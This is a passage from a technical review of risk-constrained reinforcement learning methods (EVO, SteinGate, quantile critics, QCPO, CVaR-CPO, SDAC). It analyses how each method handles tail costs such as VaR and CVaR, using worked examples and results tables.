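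With a budget of 25 and a margin of 10, the predicted mean cost must be at most 15. EVO computes the margin from past samples before the update, so the margin is the same for every candidate policy. Two candidates with the same predicted mean are equally acceptable, even if one of them has far more expensive failures. The fitted tail changes how much the mean must fall but gives the policy no direction for reducing the tail itself. (The linearised problem in the appendix leaves $m$ out of the constraint's starting value. Followed literally, it would turn EVO back into CPO, so this is probably a slip.)

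EVO also replays extreme samples more often. It fits a second Pareto distribution to unusually high reward advantages, then gives each stored sample a priority equal to the sum of its quantile levels under the two fits. It replays samples with probability proportional to their priority. Gao and colleagues found that performance fell without this mechanism. However, their algorithm listing computes the priorities and then updates the policy on fresh samples, so it is unclear which part of the learning uses the replayed ones.

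### A quantile level that depends on the mean

If the boundary is set to the mean, the quantile level is only nominal, because the actual level depends on the share $p$ of episodes above the mean. This share is about a half for a symmetric distribution but can be much smaller when a few episodes have very high costs. With $s = 10$, $\xi = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, if half of the episodes lie above the mean, the margin is 2.3 and the constraint applies to the VaR at a tail share of 0.4. If only a fifth do, the margin is 7.4 and the tail share is 0.1. For the 90/10 policy, $p$ equals $\nu$ and the formula has no finite value.

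EVO also varies the range $\nu$, raising it when the mean cost is above the budget and lowering it, to a minimum of zero, when the mean is below. If a policy stays within the budget on average, its margin therefore shrinks until the constraint is the same as CPO's. The rule does not use the measured frequency or size of expensive episodes.

The mean is also a poor threshold for a Pareto fit, because the theory applies far out in the tail. Gao and colleagues report that the Pareto distribution fit training data from several environments more closely than the Gaussian did. They acknowledge that the Pareto fit can fail when extreme and ordinary costs are close together.

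The "zero violation" theorem also concerns the mean. It shows that the expected cost stays within the budget if the margin is at least the worst-case error of a CPO update. CPO's bound on that error is so loose that, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a trust region of 0.01, a margin that large fits inside a budget of 25 only if the largest expected cost advantage is below about 0.018.

### Reweighting the cost instead of the episode

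High costs are scarce in each new batch, so EVO adds samples from earlier policies to the fit. To correct for the change of policy, it replaces an old cost $C$ with

$$C' = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,C,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the sample. Multiplying by a probability ratio is the standard correction when estimating an average. For a distribution, the ratio should change how much each episode counts and leave its cost alone.

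Suppose that 10% of episodes under the old policy cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, and that the new policy is half as likely to produce the episodes that cost 100. Under the new policy, 5% of episodes then cost 100, but EVO's correction gives 10% of episodes a cost of 50. The mean is 5 either way, but the average over the worst 5% is 50 with EVO's correction, when it should be 100. If the new policy were instead twice as likely to produce the episodes that cost 100, the correction would create costs of 200, which no episode ever had.

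The ratio in the formula also covers a single action, while $C$ is the cost of a whole episode, so the correct weight is the product of the ratios at all the episode's steps. Over 1,000 steps this product can become extremely large or small, which would make the old samples of little use. Gao and colleagues show that the additional samples reduce the variance of the fit, but lower variance does not make the fitted tail correct.

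### EVO's results

Gao and colleagues trained EVO on four navigation and four running tasks with a cost budget of 25, for ten million steps and six seeds per task. In their plots, the average cost falls below the budget and stays there. They measure return and safety together with a normalised score, calculated from the average return divided by the share of training episodes that went over budget (plus a small constant). EVO has the highest score on seven of the eight tasks. On the point robot's goal task it scores 0.275, compared with 0.175 for CPO and 0.172 for WCSAC. On most of the running tasks it is nearly level with Sauté, a method that adds the remaining budget to the state, and the scores on HalfCheetah are 0.233 and 0.231. The combined score does not show how often each method went over budget, and the paper does not report a quantile of cost to compare with the constraint.

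The fit takes about eight seconds in a twelve-hour run. With ten samples per fit, EVO still met the limit on the average in one circle task, but it needed about twenty in the goal task.

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) later retested EVO against their own method. They found nine undocumented settings in its released code, including percentile thresholds, and chose values for them based on the EVO paper's description and limited trials. Their results are useful evidence about EVO but may understate its best performance.

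### SteinGate's reference distribution

SteinGate avoids fitting a tail. It first divides each episode cost by the budget and caps the result at 1:

$$\tilde C = \min(C/d,\,1).$$

SteinGate is then designed to keep the average of $h(\tilde C)$ below a risk limit, where $h$ is a smooth function that rises from near 0 to near 1. When $h$ is steep, this average is close to the share of episodes whose cost exceeds some level. It is neither a CVaR nor a VaR. Because $\tilde C$ is capped, costs of 26 and 1,000 count equally when the budget is 25, so SteinGate's test cannot reflect the severity of a violation.

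The user supplies a reference distribution with a smooth density $p$ between 0 and 1 and separate probabilities for a cost of exactly 0 and for reaching the budget. SteinGate measures how far the policy's costs depart from this reference with Stein's method, which uses a property of the density. For any suitable function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[f'(x) + f(x)\,(\log p)'(x)\big] = 0,$$

because the expectation is the integral of the derivative of $fp$, which vanishes at both ends. If the samples come from another distribution $q$, the average is generally not zero. The Stein discrepancy $\mathrm{SD}(q,p)$ is the largest such average over all functions $f$ of limited size. A version based on kernels, which are functions that compare pairs of samples, can be computed directly from a batch of costs without estimating the density of $q$.

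To turn the discrepancy into a bound on risk, choose the $f$ for which the expression in brackets equals $h(x) - \mathbb{E}_p[h]$. Averaging over the policy's costs then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_p[h] + B\,\mathrm{SD}(q,p),$$

where $B$ bounds the size of that $f$. The full certificate applies this to costs strictly between 0 and the budget, and adds penalties if the policy has fewer zero-cost episodes or more over-budget ones than the reference.

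SteinGate uses the certificate to decide what the next update does. If the certificate's value is within the risk limit, the update optimises reward. Otherwise it only reduces cost. The method has no multiplier that can lag, but a policy can fail the test by being safer than the reference, because the discrepancy grows with deviation in either direction. Chemingui and colleagues accept this as a consequence of letting the user define acceptable behaviour.

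### When the certificate holds

The bound requires the weight on the discrepancy to be at least 1 and at least $B$, but the default weight on the part between 0 and the budget is 0.10. The code also squares the kernel discrepancy, although the inequality uses the discrepancy itself, and this makes small departures count for even less. With these settings, the computed value is not a proven upper bound on the risk.

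The default reference density is Beta(2, 5), and the default risk limit is 0.10. The listed parameters suggest that $h$ is a steep step at half the budget. If so, the reference itself has a risk of about 0.11, because roughly 11% of a Beta(2, 5) distribution lies above one half. The certificate starts at that value and can only increase, so it always exceeds the limit.

The algorithm can still optimize reward because of a heuristic override. The override replaces the certificate with the batch average of $h$ when that average is no higher than the reference risk and practically no episode in the batch reaches the budget. In the goal tasks, which use 16 episodes per update, SteinGate would then optimize reward only when no episode exceeds the budget and at most one has a cost clearly above half of it. This rule is strict and sensible, but it can be applied without computing a Stein discrepancy.

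Another theorem shows that an update preserves the risk limit with high probability if each update keeps the predicted risk, plus a margin, within the limit. The published algorithm does not enforce this condition and only switches between reward and recovery updates. The weight the theorem requires also grows without bound as the policy's costs approach the reference.

### Compliance and return in the retest

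Chemingui and colleagues trained all methods for ten million steps with six seeds and a budget of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within the budget during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| Car, goal | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
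| Point robot, circle | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| Car, circle | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

EVO and SteinGate both keep violations rare, but SteinGate earns about three to four times EVO's return on the goal tasks. EVO's return was comparable to CPO's in the original paper, and the undocumented settings may explain why it is low here. On the car's goal task, SteinGate kept average costs low with 8, 16 or 32 episodes per update. On the point robot's goal task, with a tighter cost limit of 10, its average cost hovered around the limit.

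These rates easily satisfy a VaR limit at $\alpha = 0.1$, but whether they satisfy a tail bound depends on the size of the remaining violations, which the paper does not report. On the point robot's goal task, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes exceeded the budget. If the other episodes in the worst tenth had an average cost of 12.5, the CVaR would exceed 25 only if the violating episodes averaged more than about 109. A robot stuck in a hazard for about 110 steps of a 1,000-step episode would reach that cost.

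## Quantile critics as tail estimators

The Gaussian formula, Cantelli's inequality and EVO's Pareto fit all summarise the cost distribution with two numbers or a simple curve. A quantile critic is instead a cost critic with many outputs, each predicting a different quantile of future cost, and the average of its highest outputs estimates the CVaR. It needs no assumption about the distribution's shape, but the highest outputs are the hardest to train, and it isn't obvious how a policy update should use them.

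### Learning quantiles by regression

Let $z$ be the output for the $\tau$-quantile, the level that future cost stays at or below with probability $\tau$. For an observed cost $y$, the quantile regression loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y - z) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-z) & \text{if } y \ge z, \\ (1-\tau)\,(z-y) & \text{if } y < z. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, each observation above $z$ raises it with weight 0.95, and each observation below lowers it with weight 0.05. These effects balance when 5% of observations lie above $z$, so $z$ settles at the 0.95 quantile. The weights do not depend on distance from $z$, so a cost of 1,000 raises $z$ no more than a cost just above it, and one extreme episode cannot move the estimate far.

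A critic with $M$ outputs usually spaces them evenly, at the levels $\tau_i = (i - \tfrac12)/M$, so that each represents an equal share of episodes. An episode provides only one observation of future cost for each state it visits, so most critics bootstrap, which means that they use their own predictions for the next state as training targets. If the agent incurs a cost $c_t$ and reaches state $s_{t+1}$, the targets are

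$$y_j = c_t + \gamma\, z_j(s_{t+1}), \qquad j = 1, \dots, M,$$

and the loss averages $\rho_{\tau_i}(y_j - z_i(s_t))$ over all pairs of outputs and targets.

### Ten outputs and a tail share of 0.2

Suppose that a critic with ten outputs makes these predictions at the start of an episode.

| Level | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
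| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 24 | 44 |

Each output represents a tenth of episodes, so the two largest represent the worst fifth, and the estimated CVaR is $(24 + 44)/2 = 34$. The mean of all ten is 10. With a budget of 25, this policy meets a limit on the mean but violates the same limit on CVaR. The Gaussian formula, applied to the mean and standard deviation of the same ten numbers, gives only 28.7 because the distribution is skewed. If $\alpha$ falls between two outputs, the last one gets partial weight. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the third-largest output gets half weight, and the estimate is $(44 + 24 + 0.5 \times 13)/2.5 = 29.8$.

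Averaging the top outputs tends to underestimate the CVaR slightly, even when every output is correct. The output at 0.95 represents all episodes between the levels 0.9 and 1, but costs usually rise faster towards the top, so the average cost over that range is higher than the cost at 0.95. For exponentially distributed costs, ten correct outputs underestimate the CVaR by 6% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and by 9% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the estimate uses only one output.

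### How a quantile critic loses the tail

Much larger errors arise when a disaster is too rare for the critic to resolve. The top output estimates the quantile at level $1 - 1/(2M)$, so a disaster with probability below $1/(2M)$ does not affect any output. This threshold is 5% for 10 outputs and 2% for 25. If one episode in a hundred has a cost of 100 and the rest have zero cost, a perfectly trained critic with 25 outputs produces only zeros, although the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10.

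An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level as an input instead of using fixed levels, so it can predict any number of points in the tail, though the extra predictions do not add training data. Yang, Simão, Tindemans and Spaan used such a critic in WCSAC, their off-policy method, in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (2023).

Data are scarcest where the predictions matter most. With $N$ independent observations, the standard error of an estimated $\tau$-quantile is approximately

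$$\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N}},$$

where $f$ is the density of costs at that quantile. For exponential costs, the error at the 0.95 quantile is 4.4 times the error at the median, and at the 0.99 quantile it is ten times as large. Gao and colleagues accordingly report that EVO has lower variance than quantile regression methods. A curve with two parameters has less to learn, whether or not it fits.

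Noise can also make the outputs cross, so that the prediction for a higher level is below that for a lower one. If the critic above had swapped its outputs at 0.75 and 0.85, averaging the last two would give 28.5 instead of 34. Sorting the outputs before averaging corrects this error, but the individual predictions remain unreliable.

Bootstrapping can do the most damage. Suppose that every step carries a 4% risk of a collision that costs 100 and ends the episode, and that safe steps cost nothing. Over three steps the risk is 11.5%, so the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 58. Now train the critic with ten outputs:

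- At the last step, 96% of outcomes cost nothing, so even the 0.95 output is correctly zero.
- One step earlier, 4% of the targets are 100 and the rest are the next state's outputs, which are all zero. The 0.95 output is zero again.
- The same happens at every earlier step, however long the episode is.

Over 50 steps the risk of a collision is 87%, and the critic still predicts no cost. An ordinary cost critic does not make this error, because bootstrapping preserves averages exactly. Training on the total costs of complete episodes would also help. In the three-step case, the 0.95 output would then be 100 and the estimated CVaR 50. Warning signs usually precede real hazards, and the critic can predict more cost in states close to them, so it rarely misses the risk entirely. But each bootstrapped step rounds the distribution to $M$ values, which can remove small risks from the estimate.

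### A tail estimate that only sets the penalty

The simplest way to use the top outputs in PPO is to adjust the multiplier with them. *Residual Whole-Body Control for Contact-Aware Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Zhou, Luo and Zhang, 2026) does this for a simulated humanoid robot that pushes, pulls and carries furniture. Its method, ResCarry, has a cost critic with 32 outputs. The nominal tail share is 0.1, but the estimate averages the top four outputs, which cover the worst 12.5%. The multiplier rises when this estimate, averaged over the states in a batch, exceeds 0.25. ResCarry therefore limits the average of the tails at individual states, rather than the tail of the whole episode's cost.

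The policy update uses the ordinary cost advantage, computed from the mean of the 32 outputs. As with EVO's margin, the tail determines how strongly the update reduces cost, but not which kind of cost it reduces. Zhou and colleagues state that they do not compute a CVaR gradient, and they call the method hazard weighting.

The definition of cost weakens the connection between high predicted costs and serious failures. The discount factor is 0.97 at 50 steps per second, so half the weight falls within the first half second, while an episode can last more than 40 seconds. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. A slipping foot has a cost of 0.4 at every step, so it outweighs a fall after three steps. Zhou and colleagues cap one of their training targets at 8, near the 99th percentile of the critic's predicted costs. Since a fall adds only 1, persistent lesser hazards must account for most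 of the cost in the upper tail.

On six furniture tasks, ResCarry succeeded in 59.7% of episodes, compared with 52.7% for a version with a fixed penalty weight. ResCarry also slows or pauses the robot's planned motion when it predicts danger, so Zhou and colleagues tested the parts in a second simulator.

| Version | Success | Episodes with a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, no pausing | 49.0% | 15.7% |
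| Tail-controlled weight, no pausing | 52.3% | 13.9% |
| Tail-controlled weight and pausing | 54.8% | 11.8% |

The tail-controlled weight performed modestly better than one fixed value, 0.12. A different fixed value, or a multiplier controlled by the mean cost, might have done as well. Zhou and colleagues plot the critic's tail estimate against its limit during training, but they do not compare the estimate with the costs of the worst observed episodes.

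### QCPO and the gradient of a quantile

Reducing the tail directly requires estimating how each action affects it. Ordinary advantages cannot provide this estimate, because a quantile at one state is not the average of the quantiles at the next states. Suppose a policy chooses between two routes with equal probability. The cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 on route A and between 20 and 30 on route B. The 0.9 quantiles are 9 and 29, which average 19. Before the route is chosen, the 0.9 quantile is 28, because the worst 10% of all episodes are the worst 20% of those on route B.

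Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate correction. Let $q(s)$ be the VaR of the discounted future cost from state $s$, and $p_s$ the density of that cost. Then

$$q(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\omega\,(c + \gamma\, q(s'))\big], \qquad \omega = \frac{p_{s'}\big((q(s)-c)/\gamma\big)}{\gamma\, p_s(q(s))}.$$

The weight $\omega$ is high for next states where outcomes near the current VaR are likely. In the example, a total cost of 28 is impossible on route A and twice as likely on route B as it is overall, so route A has weight 0 and route B has weight 2. The weighted average is $0.5 \times 2 \times 29 = 29$, close to the true 28.

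Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO) turns the weight $\omega$ into an extra cost of $(\omega - 1)(c + \gamma q(s'))$ at each step. This makes the VaR approximately an expected sum of per-step costs, so PPO can replace the usual cost advantage with a quantile advantage. QCPO limits the probability of exceeding the budget, or equivalently the VaR, but does not limit the average cost beyond it.

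The weight requires densities, which a few quantile outputs describe poorly. QCPO therefore fits a Weibull tail to the highest outputs (four of them in the paper's illustration),

$$P(C > x) \approx e^{-(x/b)^a},$$

where two further networks predict the shape $a$ and the scale $b$ for each state. Unlike a Gaussian, this curve can decay quickly or slowly. But the weight evaluates the next state's density at the current state's VaR. If the next state is much more dangerous than the current one, that point lies in the middle or lower part of its distribution, where a curve fitted to the upper tail may be wrong.

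The update can go in the wrong direction even when the densities are exact. Suppose a policy takes route A, which costs between 0 and 10, with a probability of 95%, and otherwise takes route B, which always ends in disaster and costs between 90 and 100. The VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 9.5. Route B never costs close to 9.5, so its weight is zero. QCPO's cost term would then favour route B, although choosing it more often raises the VaR. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that the cost distribution is smooth and nearly uniform around the VaR, but rare disasters often violate this assumption.

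Jung and colleagues also assume that the extra cost changes by at most a constant times the KL divergence between two policies. They describe this as a continuity condition, but taken literally it forces the extra cost to be the same for every policy. For small policy changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change, so when a large change is divided into many small steps, the divergences add up to almost nothing. The theorem on policy improvement relies on this condition, so the case for QCPO rests mostly on experiments.

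Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 15, in which a robot had to reach goals without touching a wrong button, hazards or moving obstacles. They measured the share of the latest 100 episodes that exceeded the budget, over ten seeds. PPO-Lagrangian kept the mean cost near 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded the budget. QCPO stayed close to its targets of 10% and 20% on all three tasks. WCSAC, which models the tail as Gaussian, stayed at or below its target on the simplest task but missed it on the other two. On the simplest task, QCPO also achieved a higher return than WCSAC because it used the full share of episodes allowed to exceed the budget.

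These rates compare the constraint with observed episodes, which few papers on quantile critics do. They are evidence that QCPO controls the VaR at two tail shares on fairly simple tasks. They do not show whether the critic's other outputs were accurate or how high the cost was in the worst episodes. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained* (2024) estimates the quantile's gradient directly from samples instead of using the additive approximation, so its updates again depend on the few samples near the tail.

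### CVaR-CPO and the remaining allowance

*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) presents CVaR-CPO, which limits the CVaR itself. Like the critic method of Chow and colleagues, CVaR-CPO adds the remaining allowance to the state. This allowance starts at the threshold $\eta$, and including it makes the expected overshoot an ordinary value function. Zhang and colleagues bound how much the expected overshoot can differ between two policies, which lets them use a trust region, and they derive the policy update with a Lagrangian.

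A quantile critic can estimate the overshoot without a separate network, by averaging $(z_i - e)^+$ over all its outputs, where $e$ is the allowance. For the ten outputs in the table and $e = \eta = 20$, only the top two exceed the allowance, by 4 and 24, so the average overshoot is 2.8. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula then gives $20 + 2.8/0.2 = 34$, which equals the average of the top two outputs.

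He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, describe CVaR-CPO's critic as a non-crossing quantile network. In the form that they use themselves, the outputs are

$$z_i = v + u\,(p_1 + \dots + p_i), \qquad u > 0,$$

where the network produces $v$, $u$ and positive shares $p_j$ that sum to 1. Each output adds a positive amount to the one before, so the outputs cannot cross. This guarantees their order but not their accuracy.

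Zhang and colleagues report that CVaR-CPO met the safety constraints on control tasks and performed about as well as most other safe methods. In the earlier comparison with Canary, however, most CVaR-CPO runs on EcoAnt broke the tail bound at $\alpha = 0.02$. A tail this small is hard for any quantile critic to estimate, because the critic needs at least 50 evenly spaced outputs for each to represent no more than 2% of episodes.

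He and colleagues also include CVaR-CPO in a comparison on robot navigation, but they rebuilt it on TD3, an off-policy algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about the original on-policy algorithm. The rebuilt version collided in 24% of test runs, while a method that limits the mean cost collided in 4% and VIA, their own adaptation of the idea, in 1.7%. VIA's multiplier rises when the mean cost plus the VaR exceeds the budget, regardless of the CVaR. If 8% of episodes cost 100 and the rest nothing, the mean is 8 and the VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0, so their sum is within the study's budget of 10 even though the CVaR is 80. He and colleagues report average costs and collisions but not the observed average cost in the tail.

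### SDAC and longer training targets

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* presents safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), which addresses the bootstrapping error. SDAC is off-policy because it keeps a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, but it uses the same trust-region policy update as TRC and OffTRC.

SDAC blends targets that use one observed cost before the critic's prediction, two observed costs, three, and so on. The weights shrink by a constant factor, 0.97 in the experiments, with each additional step. This is a distributional form of TD($\lambda$), a standard way to blend targets of different lengths, where $\lambda$ is the factor and not the penalty multiplier. A weighted sum of quantile losses equals a single loss against the blended distribution, so SDAC needs to construct only that distribution. It works backwards through the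 stored trajectory:

1. Take the target distribution from the next step, discount it and add the current cost.
2. Blend it with the one-step target, with probability ratios to correct for data from older policies.
3. Sort the combined values and keep 50 evenly spaced quantiles as the target for this step.

In the collision example, a factor of 0.5 is enough to restore the lost risk. At the second-to-last step, the target gives equal weight to the one-step target, with a 4% risk, and complete outcomes, with a 7.8% risk. The blend has a 5.9% risk, which is above 5%, so the 0.95 quantile output becomes 100.

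The paper tests the targets on a problem with two states and random rewards, where the true distribution is known. The table shows the distance between the learned and true distributions.

| Blending factor | After 5 iterations | After 25 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step targets) | 4.81 | 2.84 |
| 0.5 | 4.62 | 2.06 |
| 0.9 | 4.14 | 0.92 |
| 1 (observed outcomes only) | 2.89 | 1.11 |

Longer targets clearly reduced the error, but relying only on observed outcomes made the estimates noisier. The distance covers the whole distribution of a reward, so this result does not test the cost tail. On a robot navigation task, higher factors led to fewer constraint violations but lower scores.

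### What SDAC does with its quantiles

SDAC's constraint uses the mean and mean square of all 25 critic outputs to compute a standard deviation, which it puts into the Gaussian tail formula. For the ten outputs in the earlier table, this would give 28.7, instead of the 34 from averaging the top outputs. As in TRC, advantages can then predict how a new policy would change the estimate. The surrogate for the squared cost has the same form as TRC's, so it also leaves out costs incurred earlier in the episode.

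The quantile critic corrects one fault in TRC by avoiding the loss based on square roots, which biased TRC's estimate of the squared cost downwards. Crossing outputs are also harmless, because neither moment depends on their order. However, with one-step targets, the critic's estimate of the mean, as well as the tail, can now omit disasters rarer than 2%. Kim, Lee and Oh acknowledge that their constraint may reduce uncertainty more than risk. They considered a CVaR constraint with a learned threshold but expected it to destabilise training, as it had in TRC's experiments.

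SDAC's other contribution is a recovery step for several constraints at once. Let $b_k$ be the gradient of constraint $k$, $F_k$ its current value and $d_k$ its limit. When no permitted step satisfies every constraint, SDAC looks for the smallest change $x$ in the policy parameters that solves

$$\min_x\; \tfrac12 x^\top H x \quad \text{s.t.} \quad b_k^\top x + c_k \le 0 \;\text{ for all } k,$$

$$c_k = \min\Big(\sqrt{2\delta\, b_k^\top H^{-1} b_k},\; F_k - d_k + \zeta\Big).$$

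The number $c_k$ is the reduction required of constraint $k$, including a safety margin $\zeta$. The square root is the largest reduction a single trust-region step could achieve for that constraint alone. SDAC therefore never requires more than that, and constraints with large gradients do not dominate. If $x$ lies outside the trust region, SDAC shortens it. With one badly violated constraint, the result is CPO's recovery step.

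Kim, Lee and Oh prove that repeated recovery steps satisfy all constraints in finite time if the constraints are convex in the policy parameters, which is not guaranteed for a neural network policy. On three simulated walking robots with limits on body tilt, body height and foot timing, SDAC met all three limits in about half as many training steps as the next-best method. Every method in this test used $\alpha = 1$, where the tail formula reduces to the mean, so the result supports the recovery step but does not test tail control.

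The evidence on tails comes from four Safety Gym tasks with a point robot and a car, using a cost limit of 0.025 per step and five seeds. At $\alpha = 0.25$, SDAC kept the average cost below the limit on all four tasks, and the second-best method had 1.78 times as many violations in training. At $\alpha = 1$, the average cost was close to the limit on three tasks and above it on the fourth. A smaller tail share therefore made the policies safer, but the paper does not report the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes or compare the critic's predictions with observed costs on these tasks.

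The implicit-quantile WCSAC, one of the baselines, earned the most reward on two tasks, but its average cost hardly changed between $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 1$. Kim, Lee and Oh attribute this to its constraint, which averages the CVaR over states instead of applying it to the whole episode.

They also attribute SDAC's better safety than OffTRC's to the quantile critic, but their own ablation on the point robot's goal task suggests that the quantile critic improved reward and the lower cost came from SDAC's surrogates. These surrogates use action values $Q(s,a)$ directly instead of advantages with probability ratios, and they and the quantile critic are the two differences between SDAC and OffTRC on this task. With only the quantile critic added to OffTRC, the score was similar to SDAC's, but the average cost settled above the limit. With only the new surrogates, the cost fell quickly,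 but the score was the lowest of the variants.

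## Tail of the whole episode or tail at each step

A quantile critic predicts the tail of future cost from a single state. A tail bound concerns whole episodes, which start in many different states, so a method has to combine many predictions into one number. There are several ways to do this, and papers call all of the results CVaR:

- Static CVaR is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of all episodes.
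- State-averaged CVaR takes the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes from each state separately, then averages the results over states.
- Nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the episode and applies CVaR at each step to the risk-adjusted cost still to come.

### Easy and hard layouts

Suppose that a robot navigates a random layout, which it sees at the start. Half of the layouts are easy and cost nothing. The other half are hard and cost 16 with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the same policy has these values:

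| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Average of 0 (easy) and 7 (hard) | 3.5 |
| State-averaged CVaR | Average of 0 (easy) and 10 (worst half of hard) | 5 |
| Static CVaR | Mean of all hard episodes | 7 |
| Nested CVaR | Worst half of hard episodes only | 10 |

The worst half of all episodes are those on hard layouts, which average 7. State averaging instead takes the worst half of outcomes on each kind of layout and averages the results. On hard layouts, that half is an equal mix of 16s and 4s, which averages 10. Including the easy layouts lowers the result to 5, even though none of their episodes are in the worst half overall. Nested CVaR takes the worse half of the layouts and then the worse half of the outcomes on them, so it covers only the worst quarter of episodes.

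With a budget of 6, this policy satisfies a constraint on the state average but violates the tail bound. Raising the budget to 8 brings the policy within the tail bound, but it still violates a constraint on nested CVaR.

### Why the state average is never too high

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that state averaging always errs in this direction. Let $s$ be the starting state. For any single threshold $\eta$,

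$$\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+ \mid s\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid s)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the CVaR for each state is the minimum of the bracket over all thresholds, so a threshold shared by all states can't give a lower value. At the best shared threshold, the left side equals the static CVaR. The state average is therefore never higher than the static CVaR, and the two are equal only if one threshold is optimal for every state.

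In the example, the best threshold is 4 for hard layouts and 0 for easy ones. A shared threshold of 4 raises the easy value from 0 to 4, and a shared threshold of 0 raises the hard value from 10 to 14. Either way, the average rises from 5 to 7. The gap disappears if every episode starts in the same state, so it matters most in tasks such as Safety-Gymnasium navigation, where the layout changes with every episode.

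Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, identify two methods that average over states: the off-policy WCSAC with a quantile critic, and SDPO, an on-policy method by Zhang and Weng. ResCarry's tail estimate also averages over states. These methods often average over all states in a batch instead of only the starting ones. With undiscounted costs and episodes of fixed length, this lowers the value further, since late states have less cost ahead of them. With discounted costs, it can raise the value instead, because a collision at step 500 counts in full from step 500 but hardly at all from the start.

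A method can avoid the error by pooling the critic's outputs for all starting states before selecting the largest fraction $\alpha$ of them. TRC and SDAC similarly compute the standard deviation from moments averaged over starting states, so differences between layouts count towards the spread. Their Gaussian formula gives about 7.5 in the example, close to the true value of 7.

Another remedy adjusts the multiplier using the static CVaR observed over completed episodes, while the policy gradient still uses the critic's tail estimates for individual states. Tetteh and Fleming cite SL-SAC, an off-policy method from 2026, as an example.

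### What nested CVaR measures

Nested CVaR is mathematically attractive because it is time-consistent, meaning that if one plan is better than another in every possible next state, it is also better now. An agent can then plan backwards one step at a time, as it would for expected cost. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that only risk measures that apply a static measure repeatedly are time-consistent.

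Applying CVaR at every step can make the measure extremely cautious. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps independently has a cost of 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of outcomes at each step all have a cost of 1, so the nested CVaR is 1,000, a total that practically never occurs. The static CVaR is about 513.

But nested CVaR can also be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose half the layouts always cost 8, and the rest cost 16 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 8 for both kinds of layout, so the nested value is also 8. The worst half of all episodes consists of every episode that costs 16 and enough of those that cost 8 to fill the half, and its average cost is 10. With a budget of 9, this policy meets the nested constraint but violates the static one. Nested CVaR is therefore neither a close approximation of static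 CVaR nor a reliable upper limit on it. None of the deep on-policy methods described so far constrains nested CVaR.

### Why static CVaR does not split into steps

Expected cost can be computed one step at a time because each next state contributes in proportion to its probability. With static CVaR, the share of a state's distribution that falls in the tail depends on how bad the other states are. In the first layouts example, the tail includes every hard episode and no easy ones, so the correct tail shares are 1 for the hard episodes and 0 for the easy ones, not 0.5 for both.

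For a fixed policy, an exact formula takes this into account. Let $p_s$ be the probability of state $s$ and $\zeta_s$ the share of the tail that comes from it. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(C\mid s),$$

where the $\zeta_s$ sum to 1 and none exceeds $p_s/\alpha$. The maximum assigns the tail to the states where it costs most. Repeating the calculation at each step gives the CVaR of a long episode, provided that the algorithm keeps track of the current tail share.

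A 2015 algorithm by Chow, Tamar and colleagues, separate from the percentile-criteria method described earlier, used this formula to choose actions as well. Several later papers adopted the algorithm. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can fail no matter how finely it divides the range of tail shares.

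Their counterexample uses rewards, so the tail is the lowest half of outcomes. Two starting states are equally likely. In one, the agent can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it and receive 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The other state always pays 10. If the agent gambles, the lowest half of outcomes averages −14. If it declines, the average is 0, the best any policy can achieve. The algorithm instead computes 4.

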